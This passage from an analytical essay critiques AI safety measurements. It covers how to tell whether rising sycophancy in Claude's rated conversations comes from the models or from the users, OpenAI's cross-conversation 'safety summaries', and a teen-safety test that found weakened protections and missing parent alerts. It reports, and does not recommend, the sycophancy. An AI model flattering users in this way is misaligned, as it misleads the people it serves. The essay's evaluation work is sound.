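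They therefore don't attribute the trend to any one cause. That seems right, since a worse model, more trusting users or a different group of raters would each produce much the same chart. Transluce's high figure for Opus 4 makes it plausible that the model contributed, but the evidence would be stronger with results for the Claude models that Opus 4 replaced.

Anthropic may already have data that could separate some of the explanations. It could compare Claude models within the same month, so that the news and the season are the same, although the people who choose each model may differ. It could also follow users who left ratings both before and after May 2025. If the rate stayed flat for them and rose only in the full sample, new raters would be the likely cause.

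It would help most if Anthropic took the first messages of rated conversations from late 2024 and late 2025 and had Claude models from both periods answer both sets, if it still has working copies of the older models. Graders should judge only the new replies, as Sharma and colleagues did in a separate experiment with invented conversations. The models would be at least partly responsible if the newer ones did worse on both sets, and if every model did worse on the later set, the requests must have changed. Anthropic's stress test on personal guidance used real conversations in a similar way, but only ones in which Claude had already been sycophantic.

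To track future trends, Anthropic could label a random sample of ordinary traffic every week and store only the counts for each model and topic, not the conversations. The results would no longer depend on who leaves ratings, but a later change of grader would be harder to correct for.

### OpenAI's safety summaries

In May 2026, OpenAI announced a safeguard against danger that becomes apparent only over several conversations. For example, a user might describe violent thoughts on Monday and ask an ordinary-looking question about a weapon on Thursday. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier warning signs. A specially trained model writes these notes. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI also trained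 ChatGPT to make better use of such context.

OpenAI tested the updates on conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations. When the warning signs and the risky request came in one long conversation, safe responses "improved by 50%" for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. When they were spread over several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

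Only the results across several conversations are direct evidence about the summaries, because within one conversation the model can already see the earlier messages. Even in those results, OpenAI doesn't separate the effect of the summaries from that of the extra training.

OpenAI gives no starting rates and doesn't say whether the improvements are relative or in percentage points. This makes their size very hard to judge, as some possible versions of a 50% improvement show:

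| Meaning of "improved by 50%" | Safe responses | Change in unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Relative increase from a low start | 20% to 30% | −12.5% |
| Relative increase from a higher start | 60% to 90% | −75% |
| Increase of 50 percentage points | 45% to 95% | −91% |

In more than 4,000 evaluations, ChatGPT's summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower score matters because a mistaken summary could make ChatGPT treat a harmless user as dangerous in a later conversation. The averages also don't show how often a summary is badly wrong, or how often ChatGPT fails to write one that it needed.

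OpenAI also compared everyday chat responses with and without summaries and found no meaningful preference between them. This suggests the summaries don't make ordinary answers noticeably worse. It is weak evidence about safety, since people may like a harmful reply as much as a safe one.

None of these figures measures behaviour in production. The tests show that ChatGPT can use earlier warning signs that testers have included. The effect on real users also depends on how often danger builds up across conversations, how often the system detects it and how people respond when ChatGPT becomes more cautious. The announcement gives no before-and-after rate from live traffic, so there is not yet a comparison that a change in the request mix could distort.

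The effect of safety summaries in production should be easier to estimate than that of a fine-tune, because OpenAI can switch the summaries off without changing the model. As long as it still had the earlier conversations or the summaries, it could take recorded conversations from users with earlier warning signs and generate each reply twice, once with the summary and once without. A live experiment would mean turning the summaries off for some people at risk of suicide, so replaying recorded conversations is probably the better choice.

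Outsiders can also test safeguards in the released product. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes tests with more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual roleplay after the launch, but some other protections got worse. The testers also discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent's account, and no alert reached the parents' side. These tests covered a different set of safeguards and can't show how often such failures occur in ordinary use. But they can reveal a protection that doesn't work in the product, a possibility that OpenAI's published tests of safety summaries can't rule out.
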